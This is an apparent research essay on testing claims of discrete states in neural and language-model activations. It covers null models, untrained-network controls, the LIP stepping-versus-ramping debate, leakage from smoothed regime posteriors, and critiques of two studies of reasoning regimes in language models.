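This takes a lot of computation but is usually manageable. Trying one to ten states, with 50 random starts for each number of states, takes 500 fits per dataset, or 99,500 for the 199 simulated datasets.

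High-dimensional vectors are harder to model, because a linear model with $p=1$ has 5.3 million coefficients for vectors of 2,304 entries. Neuroscientists have a smaller version of this problem. The anaesthesia study *Brain network integration dynamics are associated with loss and recovery of consciousness* describes a joint linear model of all brain regions as computationally infeasible and models each pair of regions separately instead. Surrogates from these pairwise models do not preserve how three or more regions vary together. With activations, a researcher can learn the compression from a separate set of texts, keep it fixed, and fit the linear model to the compressed vectors. The test then no longer covers the compression step, but the compression cannot be fitted to chance patterns in the texts under test.

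### The dispute over changing brain connectivity

Neuroscientists who study dynamic functional connectivity have argued about null data for years. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, and functional connectivity is the correlation between the signals from two regions. Many researchers compute these correlations in sliding windows of 30 to 120 seconds and cluster the results into a few "states". The question is whether these states reflect real changes in the brain or would also appear in windows of an unchanging process.

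Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024), in *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, attribute most of the apparent change in functional connectivity to sampling error. The relevant signals vary at less than 0.2 cycles a second, so a 60-second window contains at most about 24 independent readings. Even if the true correlation between two regions were always zero, about one such window in 20 would give a value beyond ±0.4. In their simulations with realistic signals, two minutes of data could not reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.7, and distinguishing 0.1 from 0.3 took about 50 minutes. In the 204 recent articles they surveyed, the median recording lasted eight minutes per participant, and 79% used some form of sliding window.

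They recommend null data that match the real recording's overall correlations, frequency content and dependence on the recent past. They write that resting-state fMRI usually shows only limited differences from such data.

Other researchers have found differences from the null. The anaesthesia study cites earlier work in which the resting brain fluctuated more often than a stationary null model. The two positions may be compatible, because a small departure from the null can be real and different statistics may detect different departures.

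Even a real departure from the null data does not identify its own cause. One possible cause is sleep. Laumann and colleagues point out that about a third of supposedly awake people enter the first stage of sleep within three minutes if they lie in the scanner with their eyes closed. Another is head movement. According to the review *Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity*, an earlier study led by Laumann suggested that movement biases these connectivity measures, while Abrol and colleagues found that it may have little effect.

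The word "stationary" has probably added to the confusion. Laumann and colleagues compare a stationary process to a frictionless pendulum, whose position keeps changing while its period does not. By the same reasoning, an HMM with a fixed transition matrix is stationary once it has run long enough for its starting state not to matter, even though it keeps switching states. Evidence that a recording is stationary therefore doesn't count against discrete states, and a slow drift towards sleep could make a recording non-stationary without them. Comparison with a linear Gaussian null can still detect an HMM's states, because data from a stationary HMM are not usually Gaussian.

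Researchers who study language models can use the model's text as an outside record, checking whether a decoded transition coincides with a change of topic or a new line of argument. *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* notes that resting-state studies have almost no outside record of what the person is doing, so researchers must look for evidence of mental changes in the scan itself.

### A readout without memory

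A researcher can also leave the data unchanged and remove the transition matrix from the model. An HMM with Gaussian states then becomes a Gaussian mixture, which assigns each reading to a state without using the readings before or after it. Ezaki, Himeno and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling state-transition dynamics in resting-state brain signals*, compared the two models on fMRI recordings from 1,003 people. They fixed the number of states at two and used recordings compressed to 15, 25 or 50 signals, with a reading every 0.72 seconds. The average phase lengths in the table follow from the switching rates they report.

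| Signals | Steps with a switch, mixture | Steps with a switch, HMM | Average phase, mixture | Average phase, HMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 17% | 5% | 4.2 s | 14 s |
| 25 | 19% | 4% | 3.8 s | 18 s |
| 50 | 17% | 4% | 4.2 s | 18 s |

The HMM's phases were roughly three to five times as long as the mixture model's, although the two models assigned the same state at 77% to 82% of time points. Only the HMM's phase durations had a peak, probably because its decoder removed many brief visits.

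The longer phases could still be more accurate, since a mixture may switch labels whenever a reading is ambiguous. Ezaki and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known states. They took the state sequence that one of the models had decoded from the real scans and drew a random reading from the corresponding Gaussian at each step. The HMM recovered the states more accurately in most conditions, even when the sequence came from the mixture, and its advantage was clearest with frequent readings and many participants. With fewer or more widely spaced readings, the mixture did about as well or better. For example, with 25 signals, ten minutes per person and a reading every 2.88 seconds, the mixture was more accurate when there were 11 or fewer participants.

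These tests show how well each model recovers states that exist, but not how either behaves on data without states, because every synthetic dataset had two states. The synthetic readings also depended only on the current state, as an HMM assumes, whereas a real fMRI signal drifts.

The mixture kept the same label at more than 80% of steps. It ignores the order of the scans, so that persistence must come from the recording. Two states could explain it, but so could the slow response of blood flow to neural activity. Simulating from a linear model fitted to the same scans would help to decide between these explanations.

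### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In AI, the obvious system to use for this check is a network with random weights.

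The experiments in that paper use probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from activations. In the first, probes used the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because random copies can contain it too. A word's part of speech is largely predictable from the word itself, and the word's vector survives a pass through random layers.

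Another experiment used the small language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The comparison networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights elsewhere. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the last random layer still accounted for about 38%. The fully trained network did only slightly better, but by the last layers its advantage was about 25 times the standard deviation of the comparison networks' results. A tiny p-value can therefore accompany a small contribution from training, so a researcher should report the size of the contribution as well as the p-value.

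In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, which makes them closer to state models. A language model described each feature in words, and the feature's score measured how well that description helped to identify the tokens on which the feature was active. The scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models.

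In another control, the trained network received a fresh random vector in place of each token. The features from this control scored near chance, far below those from random networks that read real text, so the text seems to account for much of what the score measures. Trained and randomised networks did differ in the range of tokens that features in later layers responded to. These features responded to a wider range in the trained networks, while in the randomised ones they tended to respond to one token or a few.

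Heap and colleagues' results depended on which kind of random network they used. Weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained network's than the weights from before training did. A control that keeps the trained embeddings tests what the later layers add, while one that randomises every weight tests the whole of training. Tiňo and colleagues found clusters in recurrent networks with small random weights, which is another reason to describe the random weights exactly.

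Many untrained transformers probably have long phases, because small random weights spread attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, which acts like a moving average. A trained network could therefore have a lower $p_{\text{stay}}$ than its untrained copy and still have discrete states. A higher $p_{\text{stay}}$ after training shows that learning changed the timing of the activations, but that change could be a smoother drift rather than discrete states.

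An untrained network used as a control can't write a coherent answer, so the researcher has to give it text that the trained network wrote. Other controls include networks from partway through training, which show when a feature first appears, and random rotations of the activation vectors. Rotation is useless for some state models, such as an HMM whose Gaussians have unrestricted covariances, because they fit the rotated vectors exactly as well as the originals, with the same states.

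### Another network reading the same text

Even a feature that depends on training may reflect the text more than the particular network. If a reasoning model writes a paragraph of planning and then a long calculation, almost any competent language model reading that answer will have different activations in the two parts. To test for this, a researcher gives the same answers to a second network, such as one not trained in reasoning, and fits the state model to its activations. If each network wrote its own answers, differences between the networks would be mixed with differences between the texts.

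If the phases appear only in the reasoning model, the text alone does not account for them. If they appear in both networks, they may still be real, since both may have learned to distinguish planning from calculation, but they are poor evidence of anything specific to the reasoning model.

Comparing where the transitions fall is a better test of a match than comparing average phase lengths, which can be similar even for unrelated texts and so are not enough to establish one. The researcher measures how often the two networks change state at the same sentence of the same answer, and compares this with how often they do so when paired on different answers of equal length. The comparison with different answers accounts for patterns common to all answers, such as a change near the end.

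Simpler data, such as word counts or the length of each sentence, can also replace the second network. If a state model fitted to word counts has transitions in the same places, a reader could have found those phases without examining the network.

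## Comparing switching models with continuous rivals

A switching linear model would predict activations better than a single linear model even if the activations followed one smooth, curved rule. Better prediction therefore doesn't show that the network has regimes, though researchers often draw that conclusion from this comparison instead of simulating surrogate data.

### Approximating a curve with straight lines

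Suppose one entry of an activation vector is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a second entry, one step later, equals the square of the first. This system has one rule and no discrete states. The best single line for predicting the second entry from the first is flat, because the parabola falls on the left as much as it rises on the right. That line explains none of the variance in the second entry. Two lines, one for negative values and one for positive values, explain 94% of it. In general, fitting a separate line to each of $K$ equal pieces of the range leaves $1/K^4$ of the variance unexplained, so three lines explain 98.8% and four explain 99.6%.

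The recurrent switching models of Linderman and colleagues can learn this division because the continuous state influences which regime comes next. A standard switching model has to infer the regime from recent steps. That works if the first entry drifts slowly and so tends to stay on one side of zero, and the fitted regimes will then also look persistent.

### What a fair rival needs

A fairer comparison uses a nonlinear continuous model that is about as flexible as the switching model, such as a small neural network that predicts each vector from earlier ones. In ten dimensions, a switching model with five regimes has about 845 parameters, while a single linear model has 165. A network with one hidden layer of 37 units and one noise covariance has 842.

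Parameter counts are only a rough guide, because a switching model has two other advantages over a simple rival. Its regime probabilities depend on all the earlier vectors, so it has more information than a rival that receives only the last one. It can also use a different noise level in each regime. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 during half the steps and 3 during the other half, while the rule for the next value never changes. A model given the correct noise level at each step would gain an average of 0.26 nats of log-likelihood per step over a single Gaussian, although its predictions of the next value would be no better. A rival that takes several earlier vectors as input and has a smoothly varying noise level removes both advantages.

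Both models should also train and test on the same texts and use the same compressed vectors. If the switching model gets 50 random starts at each of ten values of $K$, the continuous model should get a comparable search over its own settings.

Even a fair comparison may fail to distinguish the models. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) examined this problem with twenty models that predict which of several objects people will pick as the odd one out. In a model recovery test, the study simulated data from each model, fitted all twenty to those data, and counted how often the model that had generated the data ranked first. Letting the models reweight or remix their features improved their predictions but made the true model harder to identify. Researchers should expect the same trade-off when they make both a switching model and its rival more flexible, and can measure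 it by simulating data from each fitted model and repeating the comparison.

### Letting the target choose its own prediction

Even with a good rival, the scoring can favour the switching model. A switching model needs a regime for step $t$ to predict the vector at that step. If the researcher takes that regime from the smoothed posterior, it was inferred partly from the very vector being predicted. A single linear model has no regime to infer, so it gains nothing from this error.

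White noise shows how large the error can be. Take independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model with two constant predictions, +0.80 and −0.80. If the researcher uses +0.80 whenever the target turns out to be positive and −0.80 whenever it turns out to be negative, each prediction misses by the difference between $|y|$ and 0.80. Since $|y|$ averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, the mean squared error is

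$$E\big[(|y|-0.80)^2\big]=1-\frac{2}{\pi}\approx0.36,$$

and the apparent $R^2$, the share of variance explained, is 0.64. The true value is 0, because nothing in the past predicts the sign. Choosing between the two constants by coin toss would give an $R^2$ of −0.64, and averaging them would give 0.

The error grows with the number of regimes. With the best placement of the constants, the apparent $R^2$ is 0.81 for three regimes and 0.92 for five. In higher dimensions the error is smaller, which may make it harder to notice. In ten-dimensional white noise, using the target to choose between two constant vectors accounts for about 6% of the variance, which could be mistaken for a modest but real gain of the kind researchers report for language models.

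Testing on held-out texts doesn't help, because each held-out vector still selects its own regime. Nor does taking the smoothed regime from step $t-1$, since smoothing has already used the vector at step $t$. An honest prediction starts from the filtered posterior at the previous step and moves it forward with the transition matrix:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_j\Big[\sum_i P(s_{t-1}=i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,T_{ij}\Big]\,(A_jy_{t-1}+b_j).$$

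The forward pass makes this calculation when it computes the likelihood, so a held-out log-likelihood from the forward pass avoids the error, but an $R^2$ computed from decoded labels usually contains it. Researchers can check a scoring script by running it on shuffled vectors, where a correctly computed $R^2$ should be zero or slightly below.

### Stepping and ramping in area LIP

Neuroscientists have argued for years over how discrete and continuous models compare, beginning with models of single neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements. In the standard task, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, judges their overall direction, and reports it by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over many trials, the firing rate of many LIP neurons ramps up or down while the animal decides, and many researchers took this ramp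 to be the accumulation of evidence. But the average can also ramp up if the neuron jumps to a higher rate once per trial, at a time that varies between trials. If the jump is equally likely to happen at any time in a half-second window, the average rate rises in a straight line over that window.

*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) fits a continuous ramping model and a discrete stepping model to the spikes of 40 neurons, trial by trial. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk whose drift depends on the strength of the motion, and the rate stays there if it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at one level and jumps to a higher or lower one at a random time. The paper compares the models using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which, like BIC,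 rewards fit and penalises complexity.

Stepping had the better score in 31 of the 40 neurons. Researchers commonly treat a score difference above 10 as strong support, and by that standard stepping was better in 25 neurons and ramping in 6. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the raw spike count did, although the model was not given the choices. That comparison did not include a prediction from the ramping model.

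Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials to the inferred step times, and the average showed a sharp jump. A step model fitted to ramps would also infer step times, and aligning the trials to those times could make the average look more abrupt. Latimer and colleagues acknowledge that these plots alone cannot rule out ramping.

One of their checks suggested that the ramping model was a weak rival. They simulated spikes from both fitted models and compared the variance across trials with the variance in the real data. The stepping model had an $R^2$ of 0.40 and the ramping model had one of −0.49, so the ramping model described the variance worse than a constant would have. The stepping model had beaten a model that described the data poorly, and a better ramping model might have done much better.

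Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making”*, objected that the stepping model's step could happen at any time, while the ramping model's random walk had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used between 70 and 310 milliseconds of evidence in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If the accumulation was brief and its start time varied across trials, a step that could occur at any time would fit it better than a ramp with a fixed start.

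They also cited a task that replaced the dots with a series of shapes, each worth a known amount of evidence. LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts after each shape. If each neuron stepped only once, responses should weaken with later shapes, because more neurons would already have stepped. The recordings did not show this decline.

Latimer and colleagues had also analysed a second data set, in which the monkeys could answer whenever they were ready, and 12 of its 16 neurons favoured stepping. Shadlen and colleagues replied that only 10 of the 16 showed the ramping averages at issue, and that 4 of those 10 favoured diffusion. In their *Response to Comment* (2016), Latimer and colleagues answered that such points went beyond their claim, which was only that stepping described most of the neurons better than this diffusion model did. That is a fair defence of the original statistics,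 but the claim is much narrower than "neurons step".

### Spikes the ramping model could not explain

The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower bound. When evidence pointed away from a neuron's preferred target, the random walk could fall without limit, and the model converted negative values to a firing rate near zero. Real neurons levelled off at about 10 spikes per second.

Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for the last half-second of a trial and the model predicts 0.5 spikes per second. The expected loss for that trial is about 10 nats, or 20 points of DIC, which is close to the median difference between the two models of 22 points per neuron over all its trials. A fitted model would avoid most of this loss by making the downward drift too shallow, but it would then miss the rapid early fall in firing.

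Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, ran the original code on simulated ramping neurons. When they generated the data from the original ramping model, the comparison correctly selected ramping in all but one case. When they added 10 spikes per second to the same firing rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping. The earlier validation had succeeded because data simulated from the original ramping model contained almost no late spikes. A model recovery test can therefore succeed even when the comparison fails on real data, unless the test includes data simulated from mechanisms outside both models.

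The data from real neurons were consistent with this explanation. Of the 9 neurons whose lower firing rate was below 2 spikes per second, 5 favoured ramping, compared with 4 of the other 31. In the second data set, Zylberberg and Shadlen randomly removed spikes to lower the overall rate while keeping its time course, and the number of neurons favouring ramping rose from 4 to 8 out of 16.

Latimer, Huk and Pillow (2017), in *No cause for pause*, then compared stepping with a ramping model that had a baseline rate. Each model fitted better in roughly half the neurons. They still favoured stepping when they used only the early part of each trial, and noted that many of the neurons whose better-fitting model changed had no clear ramping averages. Even so, adding a baseline rate to the ramping model had reduced the share of neurons better fitted by stepping from about three-quarters to roughly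 half.

Like a missing baseline, spike counts that are more or less variable than the models assume, or parameters that drift during a session, can reverse the ranking by making data from one mechanism fit the other model better. A larger sample then strengthens the evidence for the wrong model, because the small penalty from the mismatch accumulates with every trial.

Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) improved both the stepping and ramping models in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons during Decision-Making*. The stepping model still described most neurons better when they allowed non-Poisson spike counts. But when they gave the ramping model a baseline and an output that flattened at high values, each model was the better description of about the same number of neurons. They compared the models by cross-validation and a fully Bayesian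 criterion, and the results held in further data sets.

In many neurons, however, the improved ramping model needed a very noisy random walk. A random walk takes roughly $1/s^2$ steps to travel a distance of 1, where $s$ is the standard deviation of each step. That is about 100 steps with $s=0.1$ and about 4 with $s=0.5$. If the walk is noisy enough and the output flattens at the top, the firing rate can move from low to high almost at once. Zoltowski and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model may be less distinct than their names suggest. I think the choice of label matters little for those neurons, except that it would be wrong to report a discovery of discrete states.

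### Recording many neurons at once

One neuron fires too few spikes on a single trial to give a reliable estimate of its firing rate. At 20 spikes per second, it fires about 5 times in 250 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 2.2 if the spikes are Poisson. Together, a hundred such neurons fire about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 22 if their noise is independent, which reduces the relative error from 45% to 4.5%.

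In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used probes that record many LIP neurons at once. They recorded 1,084 neurons in eight sessions, with 54 to 203 in each, according to *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*. In their commentary *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) describe the results as further evidence that a drifting random walk underlies decisions.

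Researchers could now examine the combined activity of neurons on individual trials, which changed the evidence more than another model comparison would have. But as Latimer and colleagues had pointed out in 2015, a population's combined activity can ramp even when each neuron steps. If 100 neurons each jumped at an independent time, the fraction that had jumped would rise smoothly, with a standard deviation across trials of at most 0.05. Larger variation across trials would require the jump times to be correlated, perhaps because a shared, continuously varying signal changed how likely each neuron was to jump. One possibility Steinemann and colleagues set out to test was that diffusion exists only at the level of the population.

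The same distinction applies to artificial networks. A single feature may switch on and off while the whole activation vector changes gradually, so it should be clear whether a claim about discrete states refers to the feature or the vector.

### Models that predict equally well

The LIP dispute was between two fixed accounts. A more flexible model could in principle learn whether the activity steps or ramps, but it could also predict well and still get this wrong. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, tested this with a model whose hidden variable determines when neurons fire and moves over an energy curve, like the simulated particles in wells. A smooth slope in the curve corresponds to ramping, and wells separated by barriers correspond to discrete states.

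The earlier preprint *Beyond generalization* (2019) reports fitting the model to synthetic data with a known true curve. Many of the models that appeared during fitting predicted equally well but had the wrong features. Fitting proceeds in small steps. Early models lack some of the true features, and late ones add features that match noise. Between these stages, held-out likelihood may hardly change.

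Comparing held-out predictions is insensitive to a small false bump in the curve, even though the bump could be the barrier that turns one state into two. If the bump worsens predictions by a small amount, $\delta$ nats per reading, a standard approximation gives the difference between the two models' scores on each reading a variance of about $2\delta$. The total loss then exceeds two standard errors only after about $8/\delta$ held-out readings, which is 80,000 readings when $\delta$ is 0.0001.

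Genkin and Engel select models by whether their features recur across two parts of the data. They fit the model to each part and compare curves of equal complexity. True features should be the same in both curves, unlike those caused by noise, so they keep more complex curves only while the two fits agree. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* extends the method to activity that changes systematically during a trial, such as a decision, and *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* later applied it to recordings from another decision area.

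This method protects against noise, but not against an assumption that both fits share, such as an HMM's discrete states. Genkin and Engel's energy curve is a better starting point because it can have one well, several or none, so agreement between the fits to the two halves is more informative about the data. Michalowski cautions in the news item *How to figure out what you don't know* that the approach may not work in every situation.

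### Models with both kinds of variation

Some models allow both discrete and continuous variation. Costacurta, Duncker and colleagues (2022) developed one for mouse behaviour in *Distinguishing discrete and continuous behavioral variability using warped autoregressive HMMs*. An ordinary autoregressive HMM gives each state a fixed rule of movement, so it may represent a slow turn and a fast turn as two states, and could need 30 states for ten movements at three speeds.

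The warped model adds a second variable that changes how a state's rule operates. In the version that alters speed, documented in SSM's *Time-warped autoregressive HMM (TWARHMM)*,

$$x_t-x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{A_{z_t}x_{t-1}+b_{z_t}}{\tau_t},\ \frac{Q_{z_t}}{\tau_t}\right),$$

where $z_t$ is the state, $Q_{z_t}$ is its noise covariance, and $\tau_t$ is a time constant. Doubling $\tau_t$ halves the average movement per step, so one state can cover both turns.

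In depth-camera recordings of mice, Costacurta and colleagues found that the ordinary model assigned duplicate states to the same behaviour. The warped model performed about as well with fewer states, and its results also reflected how vigorously the animals moved. In a language model, a state for "calculating" might also split in two if the activations changed faster in terse answers than in wordy ones.

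The added variable, $\tau_t$, also involves assumptions. In the code, it takes values from a list chosen by the user, and by default it keeps its value with probability 0.98 at each step, so under the prior one speed lasts about 50 steps on average. A researcher who reports long periods of fast or slow dynamics would have to vary that probability too.

Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, address a different artefact. A recurrent switching model changes its rule abruptly at the border between regimes, which can create oscillations there that the real system lacks. For example, suppose a value falls by 0.3 whenever it is above zero and rises by 0.3 whenever it is below. Starting from 0.1, it alternates between −0.2 and 0.1 forever, changing regime at every step. If the steps instead shrink smoothly near zero,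 as in $x_{t+1}=x_t-0.3\tanh(2x_t)$, the value goes from 0.1 to 0.04 to 0.02 and settles toward zero.

Their model blends the linear rules across the border. The direction of movement at a point $x$ is roughly

$$f(x)=\sum_j\pi_j(x)\,(A_jx+b_j),$$

where the weights $\pi_j(x)$ add up to 1 and change smoothly from place to place. A Gaussian process supplies the prior over $f$, and the fit also shows how uncertain the dynamics are in each region. Very sharp weights bring back the abrupt switching model, while broad ones describe a single curved rule. Since both possibilities belong to one model, the researcher can examine how gradual the change is instead of choosing between two separately built rivals.

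A continuous process can also cause a discrete change. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* models a decision as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a bound. Each neuron has one weight relating its firing to the accumulated evidence before the bound is reached and another afterwards, and all the neurons recorded together change weights at the same moment. If each neuron's two weights are equal, the model reduces to bounded accumulation without a switch. The full model and this special case have the same accumulator, noise and kind of spiking, so comparing them tests only the switch.

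## Two studies of discrete reasoning states in language models

Two studies of how language models reason also rely on comparing a switching model with a single linear rule. Carson and Reisizadeh describe four regimes in answers from eight models, while Harrasse and colleagues describe "latent policies" that become more elaborate when a model learns to reason step by step. Both found real regularities in the activations, but neither ran its pipeline on data simulated from a continuous process, so neither shows that the regularities are discrete.

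### Four regimes from eight models

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 written answers to questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, which contained about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence changes. They dropped changes with a length of 10 or less in their normalised units, which they regarded as jitter. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find 40 dimensions that held about half the variance.

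One linear rule for all the data predicted the next vector with an $R^2$ of about 0.51. A histogram of its error sizes had several peaks, which they took as a sign of several regimes. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the errors, used AIC and BIC to help choose four groups, and then fitted a switching model with four regimes. Its $R^2$ on held-out answers was about 0.68. They interpret the regimes as phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops, but don't report checking these names against the text.

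The comparison of 0.68 with 0.51 is not quite fair, because the single rule apparently worked in the full space. When both models used the 40 dimensions, one regime scored 0.58 and four scored 0.74. The paper does not explain why the four-regime model has two different scores. Four regimes that each only added a constant to the current vector scored 0.35, so having a linear rule mattered more than switching between several.

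### What else could create the four groups

The regimes could partly reflect which network wrote each answer. Suppose two networks each produce one number per sentence. The numbers vary at random around +2 in one network and −2 in the other, with a variance of 1 in each, so neither network has regimes. In the pooled data, the correlation between neighbouring sentences is 4/5, so a single line explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance. A switching model can explain up to 80% by giving each network its own regime, even though no answer ever changes regime. This gain of 16 points happens to equal the gain from 0.58 to 0.74.

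The networks in the study did differ. A switching model trained on Llama-2-70B's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on the same network and problems, 0.65 on Llama's answers to a different set of questions, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B's answers to GSM8K. The networks' vectors also have different lengths, from 2,048 entries in Gemma-2B to 8,192 in Llama-2-70B, and Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain how they placed the vectors in the same 40 dimensions.

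Pooling cannot fully explain the good fits, because switching models trained and tested on a single network and task scored between 0.69 and 0.74. But there are no single-regime scores for those cases, so it is unclear how much the regimes contributed. It would help to know how accurately the regime labels identify the network and the task.

Pooling could also explain the peaks in the histogram. In 40 dimensions, a random Gaussian vector whose entries have a standard deviation of 1 has a length of about 6.3, give or take 0.7. A second network with errors 1.5 times as large would therefore add a separate peak at about 9.4. BIC would also favor an extra group for that network. A 40-dimensional Gaussian adds 861 parameters to a mixture, so with 40,000 errors it has to improve the fit by about 0.11 nats per error. Separating two equally common networks with these error sizes would improve the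 fit by about 0.9 nats per error.

Filtering out small changes may also have contributed. If changes in one dimension follow a single bell curve around zero, dropping the small ones leaves a group of rises and a group of falls with a gap between them. The effect is probably weaker in many dimensions, where few vectors lie near the centre. It also depends on how many changes the filter removed, which the paper does not report.

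The mixture model ignores the order of the sentences, so its groups are not evidence that regimes persist. The switching model has a transition matrix, but Carson and Reisizadeh do not report its values. The main dataset has about four transitions per answer, so it could hardly contain long phases in any case.

### Whether the regimes used later sentences

A formula in the main text conditions the regime probabilities on the vectors up to the current sentence, which would make them filtered. But Carson and Reisizadeh write that they obtained the probabilities by forward-backward inference, and their appendix defines the same symbol using the whole answer. If they used those smoothed probabilities, the regime used to predict each vector was inferred partly from that vector.

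This leakage would probably explain only a small part of the gain. Suppose the errors vary equally in all 40 dimensions and the four predictions form a tetrahedron around their mean. On average, a target lies 1.19 standard deviations from the mean in the direction of the nearest corner, so using the nearest prediction for each target removes about $1.19^2/40$, or 3.5%, of the error variance. This would raise $R^2$ by about 1.5 points, compared with the 16 points gained. The effect could be much larger if a few directions dominate the errors.

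### Shifts in belief

Carson and Reisizadeh also tested the model against a separate measurement. They gave two language models misleading prompts at preset steps in a chain of reasoning, which produced about 3,000 sequences of roughly 50 sentences each. After each sentence, they asked the language model whether a false claim was true and recorded a belief score, $P(\text{True})/(P(\text{True})+P(\text{False}))$. Most scores were close to 0 or 1. Carson and Reisizadeh fitted the model with three regimes.

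The switching model predicted whether Llama-2-70B would eventually accept the claim with 88% accuracy, compared with 68% for a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with continuous states. Its $R^2$ for predicting the next vector was 0.72, while the GRU's was 0.48 in the paper's table and about 0.57 in the text. For Gemma-7B, the switching model's accuracy was 85% and the GRU's was 65%.

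A fair comparison needs a flexible continuous model such as a GRU, but this one may have been poorly trained. A GRU can use all the earlier vectors, so a good one should perform nearly as well as a switching model that uses only the past. This GRU has 256 units and about 240,000 parameters, compared with about 7,400 for the switching model, so it may have overfitted. Leakage could also have widened the gap between the two models.

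The clustering of the scores near 0 and 1 is weaker evidence for discrete beliefs than it seems, because the formula for the score flattens at both ends. If the logarithm of $P(\text{True})/P(\text{False})$ followed a single bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5, 78% of the scores would still be below 0.2 or above 0.8. The misleading prompts also change the text abruptly, so abrupt changes in the activations may not come from the network's own dynamics. The fitted model may still help predict when misinformation will succeed.

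### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with versions trained to reason at length, on four sets of problems. Studying differences between networks is a better use of these methods because some of the decoder's effects should cancel when both networks go through the same pipeline. Their encoder, based on CEBRA, learned to place neighbouring sentences from the same answer close together. They then fitted a switching model, using BIC to choose the number of regimes, and decoded it with smoothed probabilities.

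Each cell in the table gives the base model's value, then the reasoning model's. The effective number of states, $K_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equally common states that would have the same spread as the states the network used. The total variation distance (TVD) measures how far the rows of the transition matrix are from uniform. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Models | $K_{\text{eff}}$ | $p_{\text{stay}}$ | TVD | $p_{\text{stay}}-1/K_{\text{eff}}$ |
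|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

The paper's title refers to persistent states, but $p_{\text{stay}}$ rose in only two of the four pairs and hardly changed in the others. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this and emphasise TVD, which rose in all four. They interpret the rise in TVD as a sign of more differentiated transition structure.

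However, the last column reproduces every TVD value to within 0.02. The TVD of a row is the total amount by which its entries exceed $1/K$. If only the probability of staying exceeds $1/K$, the TVD equals that probability minus $1/K$, regardless of where the chain goes when it leaves. The increase in TVD therefore gives almost no information beyond the other two measurements. In Qwen-14B, persistence did not rise, so the whole increase comes from BIC selecting more states.

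Their spectral gaps give some evidence of order among the states. The spectral gap is 1 minus the size of the transition matrix's second-largest eigenvalue, and a smaller gap means that the starting state affects the chain's later states for longer. The reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B had a gap of 0.07. Let $c=(1-p_{\text{stay}})K/(K-1)$. If a chain is equally likely to move to each of the other states, its gap is $c$, or 0.26 here. If it moves only between neighbouring states on a line, its gap is $c(1-\cos(\pi/K))$, or 0.04. All eight averages are closer to the second value. Reasoning stages in a fixed order could produce such small gaps, but so could a drifting quantity divided into bands.

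Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewards for whole answers make a network more likely to persist with one strategy. Three of their four reasoning models are a poor test of this, because they were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers rather than trained with rewards. When the researchers themselves trained Llama on such answers, $p_{\text{stay}}$ fell.

### How much the regimes improve prediction

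On GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 problems, switching raised $R^2$ by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear model. The gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six comparisons, with averages of 0.080 for the base model and 0.048 for the reasoning model. If training had made the activations more regime-like, we might expect the reasoning model to show the larger gain.

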